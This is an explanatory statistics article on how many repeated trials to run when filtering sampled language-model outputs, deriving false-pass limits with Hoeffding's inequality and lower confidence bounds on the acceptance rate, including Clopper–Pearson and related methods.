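# Setting how hard to check sampled language model outputs, using a lower confidence bound on the acceptance rate

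## Proposals, repeated trials and the acceptance rate

Developers often generate many outputs with a language model and keep those that pass an automatic test. The model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so the same request can give different outputs. If the test also uses a model, the same output can pass on one run and fail on the next. A common remedy is to run the test several times on each output and keep only the outputs that pass often enough.

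How strong the evidence from a pass is depends on how many times the test runs and on the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that pass. The developer chooses the number of runs, but the acceptance rate depends on the models and the test, and the developer can only estimate it from a limited sample. By chance, that sample may make the rate look higher than it is. A lower confidence bound is a deliberately low estimate, calculated so that it rarely exceeds the true rate.

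### Five strategies for one coding problem

In *EXECTUNE*, Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) needed examples of good advice for solving coding problems. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is given a problem and its solution and writes a strategy, which is a few hints without the code. A weaker and cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, then uses the problem and the strategy to write a program. Unit tests score the program by running it on inputs with known answers. One problem in the dataset is to write a function that checks whether every title on a reader's list is on a bookshelf. A workable strategy is to turn both lists into sets and test whether the bookshelf's set contains the reader's.

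The strategies that work become training data for a small model that later writes the hints. On the KodCode benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku solved 68.7% of problems alone, 72.6% with hints from the untrained small model, and 76.7% with hints from the trained one.

Each strategy is a proposal, and the distribution it comes from (here Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampled with some randomness on one problem) is the proposal distribution. A trial is one attempt by the weaker model with that strategy, which succeeds or fails. A proposal's success probability q is the chance that a single trial of it succeeds. Because q can't be observed directly, the check runs K trials and passes the proposal if the share of successes reaches the passing threshold τ.

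The table below uses invented numbers, with K = 10 and τ = 0.7. It includes q, which a real developer would not see. S marks a success and F a failure. The last column is the binomial probability of at least seven successes in ten trials.

| Strategy | True q | Ten trials | Share of successes | Result | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | S S S S F S S S S S | 0.9 | pass | 98.7% |
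| 2 | 0.8 | S F S S F S F S F S | 0.6 | fail | 87.9% |
| 3 | 0.6 | S S F S S F S S F S | 0.7 | pass | 38.2% |
| 4 | 0.5 | F S F S S F F S F F | 0.4 | fail | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0.2 | F F F S F F F F S F | 0.2 | fail | 0.1% |

The check kept strategy 3 and rejected strategy 2, even though strategy 2 is better. The check worked correctly, but with ten trials, a strategy that works 80% of the time misses the threshold about one time in eight.

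The acceptance rate A is the probability that a fresh proposal passes the check. It is the average of the last column, weighted by how often the strong model writes each strategy. If the strong model wrote only these five, each equally often, A would be 48.4%. The accepted distribution is the distribution of proposals given that they passed. Each strategy's probability in it is its original probability times its chance of passing, divided by A. In this example, strategy 1 rises from 20% of proposals to 41% of accepted ones, strategy 4 falls from 20% to 7%, and strategy 5 falls to almost zero. The check raises the average q from 0.60 to 0.79.

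The acceptance rate A depends on the check as much as on the model. With the same five strategies, raising the threshold τ to 0.9 cuts A to 23%, and doubling K to 20 at the original threshold changes it to 44%.

The version with K trials and a threshold comes from the theoretical part of the *EXECTUNE* paper. In the experiments, the strong model also rewrote failed strategies after seeing feedback, and Lingam and colleagues give no values for K or τ. The example is therefore useful for illustrating the arithmetic, but it doesn't show the arithmetic being used in practice.

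### Oversight by sampled behaviour

A check of this kind is a modest form of oversight because it controls which model outputs have an effect. It needs no access to a model's weights, the learned numbers inside it. Lingam and colleagues, for example, use Claude 3 Haiku through a commercial interface that doesn't let them inspect its weights, so they observe what the model does with a strategy, several times if needed, and decide from that. The evidence covers only what the trials measure. Unit tests are by far the most common check on synthetic code, according to *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), and they can miss edge cases, so a high q means a high chance of passing the tests but not necessarily of being correct.

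Other systems use the same structure with different components. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have a model answer and then ask several copies of a model to vote on the answer. If too few approve, the first model tries again. Each vote is a trial, the number of voters is K, and the required share of approvals is τ. In one experiment, the first model was given a maths problem, and then a user insisted on a wrong answer. It took 2,405 replies to collect 1,000 approved ones, an acceptance rate of about 42%, and 156 of the approved replies were wrong. In the other experiment, a customer service bot had to keep a passcode secret, and 1,000 of 1,137 replies were approved, or 88%.

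The maths experiment also gives a real example of A changing with τ. Watts and Sokol state a threshold of four approvals out of six. Their formula, applied to their measured approval rates, gives an acceptance rate of about 31% for a threshold of four and 43% for a threshold of three. The observed rate was 42%, so they probably used a threshold of three.

Filters for synthetic training data often use repeated attempts too, but with a different rule. *KARL* (2026), which describes a system for training search agents, ran eight attempts at each synthetic question and dropped the questions that every attempt or no attempt solved. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a similar filter for software issues, with three to twelve attempts each. These filters look for tasks of medium difficulty, so they set both an upper and a lower limit on the share of attempts that succeed. In the first round of *KARL*,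 1,218 of 13,882 questions (8.8%) remained after several filters, so this figure is not the acceptance rate of the repeated-attempt step alone.

### What a lower confidence bound promises

With five known strategies, we can calculate A by multiplication. A real strong model can write far too many strategies to list, each with its own unknown q. A developer can instead estimate A by running a pilot, which means drawing M proposals, checking each one, and recording the share that pass. The five proposals in the table make a pilot with M = 5 and an observed share of 40%, compared with a true A of 48.4%. The observed share could have been much further from A by chance, since in about one in sixteen pilots of this size, either none or all of the proposals would pass.

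The guarantee that Lingam and colleagues prove for accepted proposals has A in the denominator, so overestimating A makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. The bound on A therefore has to be a lower bound.

Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, give the exact definition. A valid lower confidence bound is a number computed from the sample that lies at or below the true value with at least a stated probability, whichever distribution in the permitted family the sample came from. For the acceptance rate, write L for the bound and β for the confidence error, the allowed probability that the pilot misleads:

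P(L ≤ A) ≥ 1 − β, for every possible value of A.

In this statement, A is fixed and L is random, because L changes from pilot to pilot. If β = 0.05 and a thousand teams each ran their own pilot on the same models and check, we would expect at most about fifty of them to get an L above A.

If one pilot yields L = 0.35, it does not follow that A exceeds 0.35 with probability 95%. The 95% describes the procedure, whereas the L from a completed pilot is either below A or above it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this mistake the fundamental confidence fallacy and illustrate it with a deliberately useless procedure that still meets the definition. In the present case, such a procedure could be a program that ignores the pilot and prints L = 0 with probability 95% and L = 1 otherwise. Since 0 is never above A, this is a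 valid bound at β = 0.05. Yet anyone who sees it print 1, and knows that some proposals fail, can tell that this particular bound is wrong. Sensible bounds do use the data, but that does not make 95% the probability that a particular L is below A.

In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found that people often misread a confidence interval as a range of probable true values.

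For setting up a check the narrower reading is enough, I think most practitioners would find, once they see what it licenses.

Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, held that someone who uses one decides to "behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies inside it (quoted by Morey and colleagues). A developer does this by setting K as though A were at least L. If the developer follows this rule across many projects, A will be below L in at most a fraction β of them in the long run.

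### Hoeffding's inequality

To get from an observed share to a bound, one needs to know how far an average can stray from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality answers this without any knowledge of the underlying distribution. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent outcomes, each between 0 and 1, let X̄ be their mean and let μ be the expected value of that mean. Then for any t > 0,

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²),

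and the same limit holds for falling short of μ by t or more. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states the result for sums of variables with arbitrary ranges, and dividing by n gives this form.

For n = 100 and t = 0.1, the right-hand side is e^(−2), or 13.5%, so the chance that a fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100 tosses is at most 13.5%. The exact chance is 2.8%. The bound is valid but can be loose, because it must hold for every distribution on the interval.

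The outcomes have the required limited range, since a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994), a reprint of the 1963 paper, gives bounds that depend only on the endpoints of the ranges. The outcomes need not share one distribution, but if they don't, μ is the average of their expected values. The number n must be fixed in advance. Watts and Sokol kept going until they had 1,000 approvals, so their total was random, and the inequality in this form does not strictly apply.

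Independence takes more care because the software may store the answer to the first call and return it for the other nine. If it does, the ten trials are copies of one trial, and strategy 5 in the table passes with probability 20% instead of 0.1%. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, includes a step that prevents stored answers from replacing repeated judge runs. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses a fresh context for each query to the judge, so that no verdict can influence the next.

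Repeated trials are also useful only when their outcomes vary at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models identical comparisons fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the fifty-trial verdict with 95% probability. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowered the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 0 in Qwen3.6-27B. The chance that two calls with the same prompt disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%. The inequality still holds when outcomes barely vary, but q for any one proposal is then close to 0 or 1, so nine further trials add almost nothing to the first.

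In the same experiment, the estimated effect of the prompt's wording on the verdict grew almost fivefold as the repeated calls became more consistent. If all K trials use one wording, q is the chance of success under that wording, and more repeats cannot show whether a paraphrase would have reversed the result.

### Two finite samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies at two levels, which are easy to confuse. Within one proposal, n is K, the outcomes are trial results, and the expected value is that proposal's q. Across the pilot, n is M, the outcomes are whole verdicts (pass or fail), and the expected value is A.

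A pilot of 100 strategies with ten trials each contains 1,000 trials but only 100 verdicts, so n is 100. For a deviation of 0.1 in the acceptance rate, the inequality then gives a probability bound of 13.5%. Using n = 1,000 would give about two in a billion, which is badly overconfident. The overall share of successful trials does not estimate A either. In the table, that share is 28 out of 50, or 56%, and it estimates the average q, which is 0.60, while A is 0.484.

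For the pilot, the proposals must be independent of each other. The rewriting step in the *EXECTUNE* experiments breaks this requirement, because a strategy revised after a failure depends on the previous draft and no longer comes from the original proposal distribution. A pilot meant to estimate A for first drafts should therefore count only first drafts.

Increasing K and increasing M also have different effects. Quadrupling M halves the deviation that the inequality allows at a given error probability and leaves A unchanged. Raising K makes each verdict more reliable and changes A itself. For the five strategies at τ = 0.7, A drifts towards 40% as K grows, because eventually only strategies 1 and 2 pass. A very large pilot with K = 10 would converge on 48.4%, which includes lucky passes, rather than 40%.

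## What passing the check proves about a proposal

A pass is evidence about a proposal's success probability q. Lingam and colleagues derive an upper limit on the share of accepted proposals with a low q, and a lower limit on their average q. Both follow from Hoeffding's inequality in a few lines.

### From one pass to the accepted distribution

A proposal counts as bad if its q is τ − η or less. The margin η leaves a gap below the threshold τ because we can't distinguish a q of 0.699 from a q of 0.7 with any practical number of trials. With τ = 0.7 and η = 0.2, a proposal is bad if its q is 0.5 or less. In the earlier example, strategies 4 and 5 are bad. Strategy 3, with q = 0.6, is below the threshold but doesn't count as bad because it lies in the gap.

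A bad proposal can pass only if its share of successes exceeds its q by at least η. Hoeffding's inequality, with n = K and t = η, limits the probability of that:

P(pass | bad) ≤ e^(−2Kη²) = δ.

With K = 10 and η = 0.2, the false-pass bound δ is e^(−0.8), or 44.9%.

This tells a developer how often bad proposals pass. Someone holding an accepted proposal needs the reverse, the probability that a proposal is bad given that it passed. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

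P(bad | pass) = P(bad) × P(pass | bad) / A ≤ δ/A.

The last step replaces P(bad), which the developer doesn't know, with 1.

The limit on the average follows. At least 1 − δ/A of the accepted distribution has a q above τ − η, and the rest has a q of at least 0, so

mean q of accepted proposals ≥ (τ − η)(1 − δ/A).

In these formulas, A is the true acceptance rate and nothing is random, so they hold for every margin η at once. A developer can therefore try several values of η and keep the best result. Sampling error arises only when the developer replaces A with an estimate from a pilot.

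### Why a rarely passed check can prove less

Suppose every proposal is either strong, with q = 0.9, or weak, with q = 0.5. If the check requires at least seven successes in ten trials, a strong proposal passes with probability 98.7% and a weak one with probability 17.2%. The table gives the rounded expected numbers for 1,000 proposals under this check and under a stricter one that requires ten successes in ten.

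| Strong proposals | Weak proposals | Successes required | Strong ones that pass | Weak ones that pass | Acceptance rate | Weak share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 7 of 10 | 494 | 86 | 58% | 15% |
| 50 | 950 | 7 of 10 | 49 | 163 | 21% | 77% |
| 50 | 950 | 10 of 10 | 17 | 1 | 1.8% | 5% |

When the test requires seven successes, it treats a given proposal the same way whichever model wrote it. But 15% of accepted proposals are weak when half of all proposals are strong, and 77% are weak when only one in twenty is strong. In the second case, the acceptance rate is a sign that most accepted proposals are weak, because at 21% it is barely above the 17.2% that would result if every proposal were weak.

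A low acceptance rate does no harm if the false-pass probability is even lower. Requiring ten successes cuts A to 1.8%, but a weak proposal then passes only once in 1,024 attempts, and 95% of accepted proposals are strong. However, about two thirds of strong proposals fail.

If δ equals A, every proposal could be bad and pass as often as Hoeffding's inequality allows. The limit on the share of accepted proposals that are bad is then 100%, and the limit on the mean is zero. These limits hold for any check, even one that ignores the trials. Lingam and colleagues suggest choosing K and η so that δ is no larger than a lower confidence bound on A, and they call the resulting guarantee nonvacuous, but a δ that just meets this condition may give a limit close to 100%. Their more cautious option, with δ at most half of the lower bound, still allows up to half of the accepted proposals to be bad.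 To show that at most 5% are bad, a developer needs δ to be at most A/20.

### Where the bound loses strength

For the five strategies, with K = 10, τ = 0.7 and η = 0.2, δ/A is 92.8%, while the true share of bad strategies among those accepted is 7.1%. Because the example fixes every q, we can remove each part of the difference in turn.

| Calculation | Resulting limit on the bad share |
|---|---|
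| δ/A | 92.8% |
| Multiply by the true share of bad proposals, 40% | 37.1% |
| Replace δ with the exact chance that a strategy with q = 0.5 passes, 17.2% | 14.2% |
| Use each bad strategy's own chance of passing | 7.1% |

A real developer can recover only the loss from using δ, because exact binomial probabilities give a sharper false-pass bound from K, τ and η alone. The other corrections require knowing how q varies across proposals. Treating every proposal as bad loses little when most of them are. In the mix with 950 weak proposals, it only rounds the true share up from 95% to 100%. Treating every bad proposal as the worst case, with q exactly τ − η, loses most when q is actually far lower. Strategy 5 almost never passes, but the formula treats it as passing as often as strategy 4.

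The lower bound on the mean is much looser. It counts every accepted strategy that isn't bad as having a q of 0.5, though they average 0.81, and counts the bad ones as zero, though they average almost 0.5. The true mean is 0.79, but the formula gives 0.036 at η = 0.2 and 0.29 at the best margin, about 0.355.

Some of this loss comes from using a single margin η. The limit on the share of bad proposals holds at every η, so it also limits the whole distribution of q among accepted proposals. The mean of q is the area under P(q > x | pass) from x = 0 to 1, so adding up the limits over all margins raises the guaranteed mean from 0.29 to 0.42. This is still below 0.60, the average q of the five strategies before any check.

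### The average proposal as a floor

In a check of this kind, a proposal with a higher q is more likely to pass, so the mean q of accepted proposals is never below the mean q of all proposals.

To prove this, write f(q) for the chance that a proposal with success probability q passes. Draw two proposals independently, with success probabilities q and q′. Because f increases with q, the differences q − q′ and f(q) − f(q′) never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. Taking the average of the product over all pairs and multiplying out gives

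E[q f(q)] ≥ E[q] × E[f(q)].

The average of f(q) is A, and E[q f(q)]/A is the mean q of accepted proposals. Dividing both sides by A gives the result. The inequality is Chebyshev's association inequality, which the *Chebyshev inequality* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics dates to 1882.

The proof also shows that the covariance of q and f(q), divided by A, is the exact size of the improvement. Jakubowski (2020), in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, proved that this covariance is zero only if one of the two quantities is constant. With at least one trial and a threshold above zero, f rises strictly with q, so the check improves the average unless all proposals have the same q.

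The simplest check has K = 1 and τ = 1, so one trial decides. The chance of passing is then q, so A equals the mean q of all proposals. If A = 0.9, accepted proposals have a mean q of at least 0.9. The formula with δ/A gives (1 − η)(1 − e^(−2η²)/0.9), whose largest value is about 0.18, at η = 0.62. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.18 and 0.9, because using the exact false-pass probability, 1 − η, raises the best value only to 0.225.

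With enough trials, the formula can exceed the floor. For the five strategies, the floor is 0.60, and the formula stays at or below it at every margin until K reaches about 310. The floor is also easy to estimate from the overall share of successful trials in a pilot.

The mean matters to Lingam and colleagues because another of their theorems uses it to limit how far the weaker model, working with hints, can fall short of a strong model. For a one-step task with a reward between 0 and 1, the weaker model's expected reward is at most 2(1 − α) below the strong model's, where α is the mean q of the hints. The theorem assumes that whenever the weaker model succeeds, it behaves exactly as the strong model would. Rewards in this range can't differ by more than 1, so the result is informative only if α is above 0.5. If the small model that writes the hints reproduced the accepted distribution exactly,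 the floor of 0.60 in the five-strategy example would limit the shortfall to 0.8, while the formula's 0.29 would be too low to be informative.

The floor holds only if the chance of passing never falls as q rises, which rules out the medium-difficulty filters of *KARL* and *SWE-Master*. Even when it holds, the floor applies only to q and doesn't show that the proposal is correct.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the corresponding question for correctness, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. In their set-up one model solves a problem and another judges the answer once. They define the verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If p is the share of all answers that are correct, a little algebra puts the gain in the same covariance form:

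gain = p(1 − p) × [P(pass | correct) − P(pass | wrong)] / A.

The bracket is not guaranteed to be positive. A judge that tends to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself may be as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model judged its own answers and the largest when the judge came from a different model family.

### What the formula still adds

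Many accepted proposals can be bad even if their mean q is above a floor. For example, if the mean q of accepted proposals is 0.60, as many as 80% of them could have a q of 0.5, as long as the other 20% always succeed. The ratio δ/A can rule this out.

With 50 trials per strategy, τ = 0.7 and η = 0.2, δ falls to 1.8% and the acceptance rate of the five strategies is 41.4%. At most 4.4% of accepted strategies can have a q of 0.5 or less (the true figure is about 0.2%). With the same η, the formula for the mean gives 0.48, which is still a weaker bound than the floor. A developer should therefore use the floor to bound the average and δ/A to bound the share of bad proposals, at least until K runs into the hundreds.

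With very few trials, the floor can give the stronger guarantee in both respects. In the example with K = 1 and A = 0.9, a mean q of at least 0.9 implies that at most 20% of accepted proposals have a q of 0.5 or less. The ratio δ/A, with η = 0.5, limits that share only to 67%.

δ/A is useful because it shrinks as K grows, since the false-pass bound falls exponentially with added trials while A levels off. The floor doesn't change with K.

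### The link to false discovery rates

Statisticians have studied the same ratio for decades in hypothesis testing, where it is the share of findings that are false. For example, a geneticist who tests thousands of genes for a link to a disease will find some that look significant by chance. The null hypothesis for each gene is that it has no link to the disease, and a finding is a rejection of that hypothesis. For a proposal, the null hypothesis is that the proposal is bad, and passing the check rejects that hypothesis.

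Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, defined the false discovery rate as the expected share of rejections that are wrong, counting the share as zero when there are no rejections. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, used a variant that considers only cases with at least one rejection, and wrote it as

π₀ × P(reject | null true) / P(reject),

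where π₀ is the share of null hypotheses that are true. For the check, π₀ is the share of bad proposals, P(reject | null true) is at most δ, and P(reject) is A. Setting π₀ to 1 gives δ/A. To turn the expression into an estimate, Storey replaces P(reject) with the observed share of rejections, which corresponds to the share of a pilot that passes. Lingam and colleagues use a lower confidence bound in the same position.

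Storey also uses p-values to estimate π₀ instead of setting it to 1. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When null hypotheses are true, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real effects produce mostly small ones. Twice the share of p-values above 0.5 is therefore a cautious estimate of π₀. In a simulation of 1,000 tests where a tenth of the null hypotheses were true, Storey's method detected 37.2% of the real effects, while the older Benjamini and Hochberg procedure detected 7.4% at a matching error rate. A developer whose proposals are mostly good likewise gets a weaker result by setting π₀ to 1, but doesn't have to estimate another unknown quantity and allow for the error in it.

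The older procedure makes that choice too. *Stopping time property of thresholds of Storey-type FDR procedures* (2015) lists it as the special case of Storey's approach with π₀ set to 1. Its inputs are the p-values of all m tests and a target error rate. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the target, and rejects the k null hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target when the tests are independent. They also showed that the procedure amounts to choosing the cutoff c that gives the most rejections while keeping

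c / (share of tests rejected at c)

at or below the target. The numerator is the false-pass probability at that cutoff and the denominator is the observed acceptance rate, so this is δ/A again.

In the earlier example, where each strategy had ten trials, the null hypothesis is that a strategy's q is 0.5 or less. The strategy's p-value is the chance that a strategy with q = 0.5 would do at least as well in ten trials.

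| Strategy | Successes in ten trials | p-value | p-value divided by the share accepted at that cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.011 | 5% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.172 | 43% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.377 | 63% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.828 | 104% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.989 | 99% |

With a target of 10%, the procedure accepts only strategy 1. The check with τ = 0.7 also accepted strategy 3, but at a ratio of 43%. Lingam and colleagues fix the threshold in advance and adjust the number of trials or the margin until the ratio is small enough. Benjamini and Hochberg keep the number of trials fixed and use the data to set how many successes to require.

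The difference between the two error rates matters when a check often accepts nothing. *The Positive False Discovery Rate* (Storey, 2003) describes a procedure that keeps the false discovery rate at 10% but rejects nothing half the time. When it does reject something, the expected share of errors among its rejections may be 20%. The paper also proves that, for independent tests drawn from a common mixture, the error rate restricted to cases with rejections equals P(null true | rejected). This is P(bad | pass), which δ/A limits, so the limit already applies to proposals that have passed.

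Passing the check limits the probability that a proposal is bad, but a particular batch can contain a larger share of bad proposals than that limit. If each accepted proposal has a 5% chance of being bad, a batch of 50 contains 2.5 bad ones on average, and about one batch in 26 contains six or more.

Other methods obtain the false-pass probability from labelled examples instead of repeated trials. In conformal selection, described in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a developer scores examples of known quality and ranks each new candidate's score against theirs. The rank gives a p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cutoff. This controls the false discovery rate for any scoring model, provided the labelled examples and the new candidates come from the same distribution.

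Because the cutoff depends on all the candidates so far, a later candidate can reverse an earlier decision. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a candidate with a p-value of 0.1 passes alone at a target of 10% but fails once a second candidate arrives with a p-value of 0.2. A developer who has already trained a model on the first candidate can't easily undo that, so Liu and colleagues propose a version that never withdraws a selection. A check with a fixed K and τ doesn't have this problem, because one proposal's result doesn't affect another's.

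*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also applies such calibration to language models that answer questions. Its method, COIN, accepts an answer when the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, which is set using an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. COIN needs answers of known correctness, whereas δ/A needs only the trial results and therefore limits only the share of proposals with a low q.

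## Running the pilot and bounding the acceptance rate from below

A developer who doesn't know A can use a lower bound L instead, which makes δ/L the limit on the share of bad proposals. This limit is valid whenever L is at or below A, so it fails with probability at most β. The limit is more useful the closer L is to A.

### Steps and advance decisions

Lingam and colleagues describe the pilot in an appendix and leave its size and confidence error open. It has four steps:

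1. Draw M proposals independently from the proposal distribution for one prompt.
2. Run the complete check on each, with the same K and τ as in later use.
3. Count the acceptances, X, and calculate the observed share Â = X/M.
4. Calculate L from X, M and β.

The developer has to fix M, β, the check and the formula for L before seeing any results. With five acceptances in 200, for example, the best valid formula gives L = 0.0099 at β = 0.05. Raising β to 0.2 afterwards would lift L to about 0.015, but a developer who adjusts β until L looks good enough can no longer say how often the procedure fails. A developer who leaves M open, watching the running count and stopping when L is high enough, needs a bound designed for repeated looks at the data.

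Fixing the check means fixing everything that affects a verdict, including both models, their temperatures, the prompt wording and the handling of calls that time out. If timeouts will count as failed trials in later use, the pilot must count them that way too, because dropping those proposals would mean estimating the acceptance rate of a different check.

### Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson

Lingam and colleagues calculate L with Hoeffding's inequality. Setting its limit for a deviation of ε, e^(−2Mε²), equal to β and solving for ε gives

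L = Â − √(ln(1/β) / (2M)).

With M = 200 and β = 0.05, the formula subtracts 0.087 from the observed share, whatever that share is. This margin is reasonable near A = 0.5, where the share varies most from pilot to pilot, but far too large when A is small. Five acceptances give a share of 0.025 and a bound of −0.062, which is uninformative because A cannot be negative.

The developer knows more about a pilot than Hoeffding's inequality uses. Each verdict is a pass or a fail, the proposals are independent and M is fixed, so X follows a binomial distribution with M draws and probability A. Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934. Their lower bound is the value of A at which X or more acceptances would have probability exactly β:

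P(Binomial(M, L) ≥ X) = β.

If A were lower than L, the observed count would be even less likely, so the method excludes those values. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains how to find L without trial and error, using a standard identity between binomial sums and the beta distribution. For a lower bound,

L = the β-quantile of Beta(X, M − X + 1).

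For five acceptances in 200, the Python call `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.05, 5, 196)` returns 0.0099. If the true acceptance rate A were 0.0099, about one pilot in twenty would produce five or more acceptances. If every proposal passes, the formula reduces to β^(1/M), which is 0.985 for β = 0.05 and M = 200.

Software often reports two-sided intervals, which split the error probability between the two ends. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval therefore has an error probability of 2.5%. For the same pilot, that lower end is about 0.008, which is a valid lower bound but lower than necessary. A developer who wants β = 0.05 should use the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval.

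### Five bounds on the same pilots

Three other formulas are common. The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound follows the same reasoning as Hoeffding's inequality but keeps a more accurate expression for the tail. Its L is the value below Â that solves

M × [Â ln(Â/L) + (1 − Â) ln((1 − Â)/(1 − L))] = ln(1/β).

The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the data instead of assuming the worst. In Maurer and Pontil's version, it subtracts √(2V ln(2/β)/M) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(M − 1)), where V is the sample variance. The Wilson bound uses a normal approximation, with the standard error calculated at the candidate value of A and not at Â. With z = 1.645 for β = 0.05, it is

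L = [X + z²/2 − z√(MÂ(1 − Â) + z²/4)] / (M + z²).

The table gives the calculated bounds for M = 200 and β = 0.05. A negative bound is equivalent to zero.

| Bound | Coverage | 60 accepted (Â = 0.30) | 20 accepted (Â = 0.10) | 5 accepted (Â = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | guaranteed | 0.169 | −0.001 | −0.048 |
| Hoeffding | guaranteed | 0.213 | 0.013 | −0.062 |
| Relative-entropy Chernoff | guaranteed | 0.225 | 0.056 | 0.0066 |
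| Clopper–Pearson | guaranteed | 0.247 | 0.067 | 0.0099 |
| Wilson | approximate | 0.250 | 0.070 | 0.0122 |

The choice between the Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds matters little with 60 acceptances, but with 20 it determines whether there is any guarantee. Suppose the check uses 50 trials and a margin of 0.2, so that δ is 1.8%. With 20 acceptances, the Clopper–Pearson bound limits the share of bad proposals among those accepted to 27%. Hoeffding's bound gives 136%, which is no limit because a share cannot exceed 100%.

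The empirical Bernstein bound is loose here because its second term alone is 0.043. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compares intervals for data with three possible values. At 30 observations, the empirical Bernstein interval was the widest, with an average width of 0.85, against 0.47 for Hoeffding.

### Why no valid bound beats Clopper–Pearson

Clopper–Pearson gives the highest guaranteed bound of any formula whose bound never falls as the number of acceptances rises. Suppose another such formula gives a bound L′ that is higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound L after x acceptances, and let the true acceptance rate A lie between L and L′. By the definition of L, the probability of x or more acceptances is then greater than β. In every pilot with x or more acceptances, the other formula gives a bound of at least L′, which is above A, so it fails more often than β allows.

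The Wilson bound is higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound in every column of the table, so there must be values of A at which it fails too often. For example, when A is just below 0.0122, a pilot of 200 produces five or more acceptances about 10% of the time, and each of those pilots gives a Wilson bound above A. The error probability is therefore about twice the stated 5%.

Many statisticians nevertheless prefer the Wilson interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend it, or a Bayesian interval with similar properties, for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the same advice for testing language models. In their simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as stated.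 The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, did worst. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice.

These results are averages over many possible accuracies, which is a sensible standard for someone who reports scores on many benchmarks. A developer setting up one check has a single A, and if Wilson fails 10% of the time at that A, its good performance at other accuracies doesn't help. The guarantee has to hold for every A, so Clopper–Pearson is the better choice here. It is also only slightly more conservative. Thulin shows that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than Wilson's by about 1/M on average, whatever the confidence level. That is 0.005 for a pilot of 200, and the one-sided bounds in the table differ by 0.002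 to 0.003.

The textbook interval is dangerous when almost every output passes. After 20 acceptances out of 20, its estimated standard error is zero, so it gives L = 1, whereas Clopper–Pearson gives 0.861.

The same pilot can also bound the average q of all proposals, which is no higher than the average q of accepted ones. Each proposal's share of successful trials is one of K + 1 known values (0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1), and the expected value of that share is the average q. Gaffke's interval, for which Abraham provides software, handles this kind of data. It reduces to Clopper–Pearson when there are only two values, and Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that its coverage is guaranteed. In Abraham's comparison, it was the narrowest of the intervals that kept their stated coverage. A developer who relies on both bounds should add their error probabilities.

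### How large the pilot must be

Hoeffding's bound is positive only if the observed share exceeds the amount subtracted, which requires

M > ln(1/β) / (2Â²).

For β = 0.05 and an accepted share of 0.05, this is 599.1, so the pilot needs 600 proposals. With 30 acceptances in 600 proposals, L is only 0.00004, whereas Clopper–Pearson gives 0.036. If A is 0.05, Â will fall below 0.05 in roughly half of all pilots, so 600 proposals give a positive Hoeffding bound only about half the time. A 95% chance of a positive bound requires about 1,000 proposals. The minimum is inversely proportional to the square of the share, so a share of 0.01 raises it from 600 to about 15,000.

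The Clopper–Pearson bound is positive after a single acceptance. If the acceptance rate is A, the chance of at least one acceptance in M proposals is 1 − (1 − A)^M, which reaches 95% at 59 proposals when A is 0.05 and at 299 when A is 0.01. The number of proposals needed to get a positive bound with a given probability therefore grows in proportion to 1/A, not 1/A².

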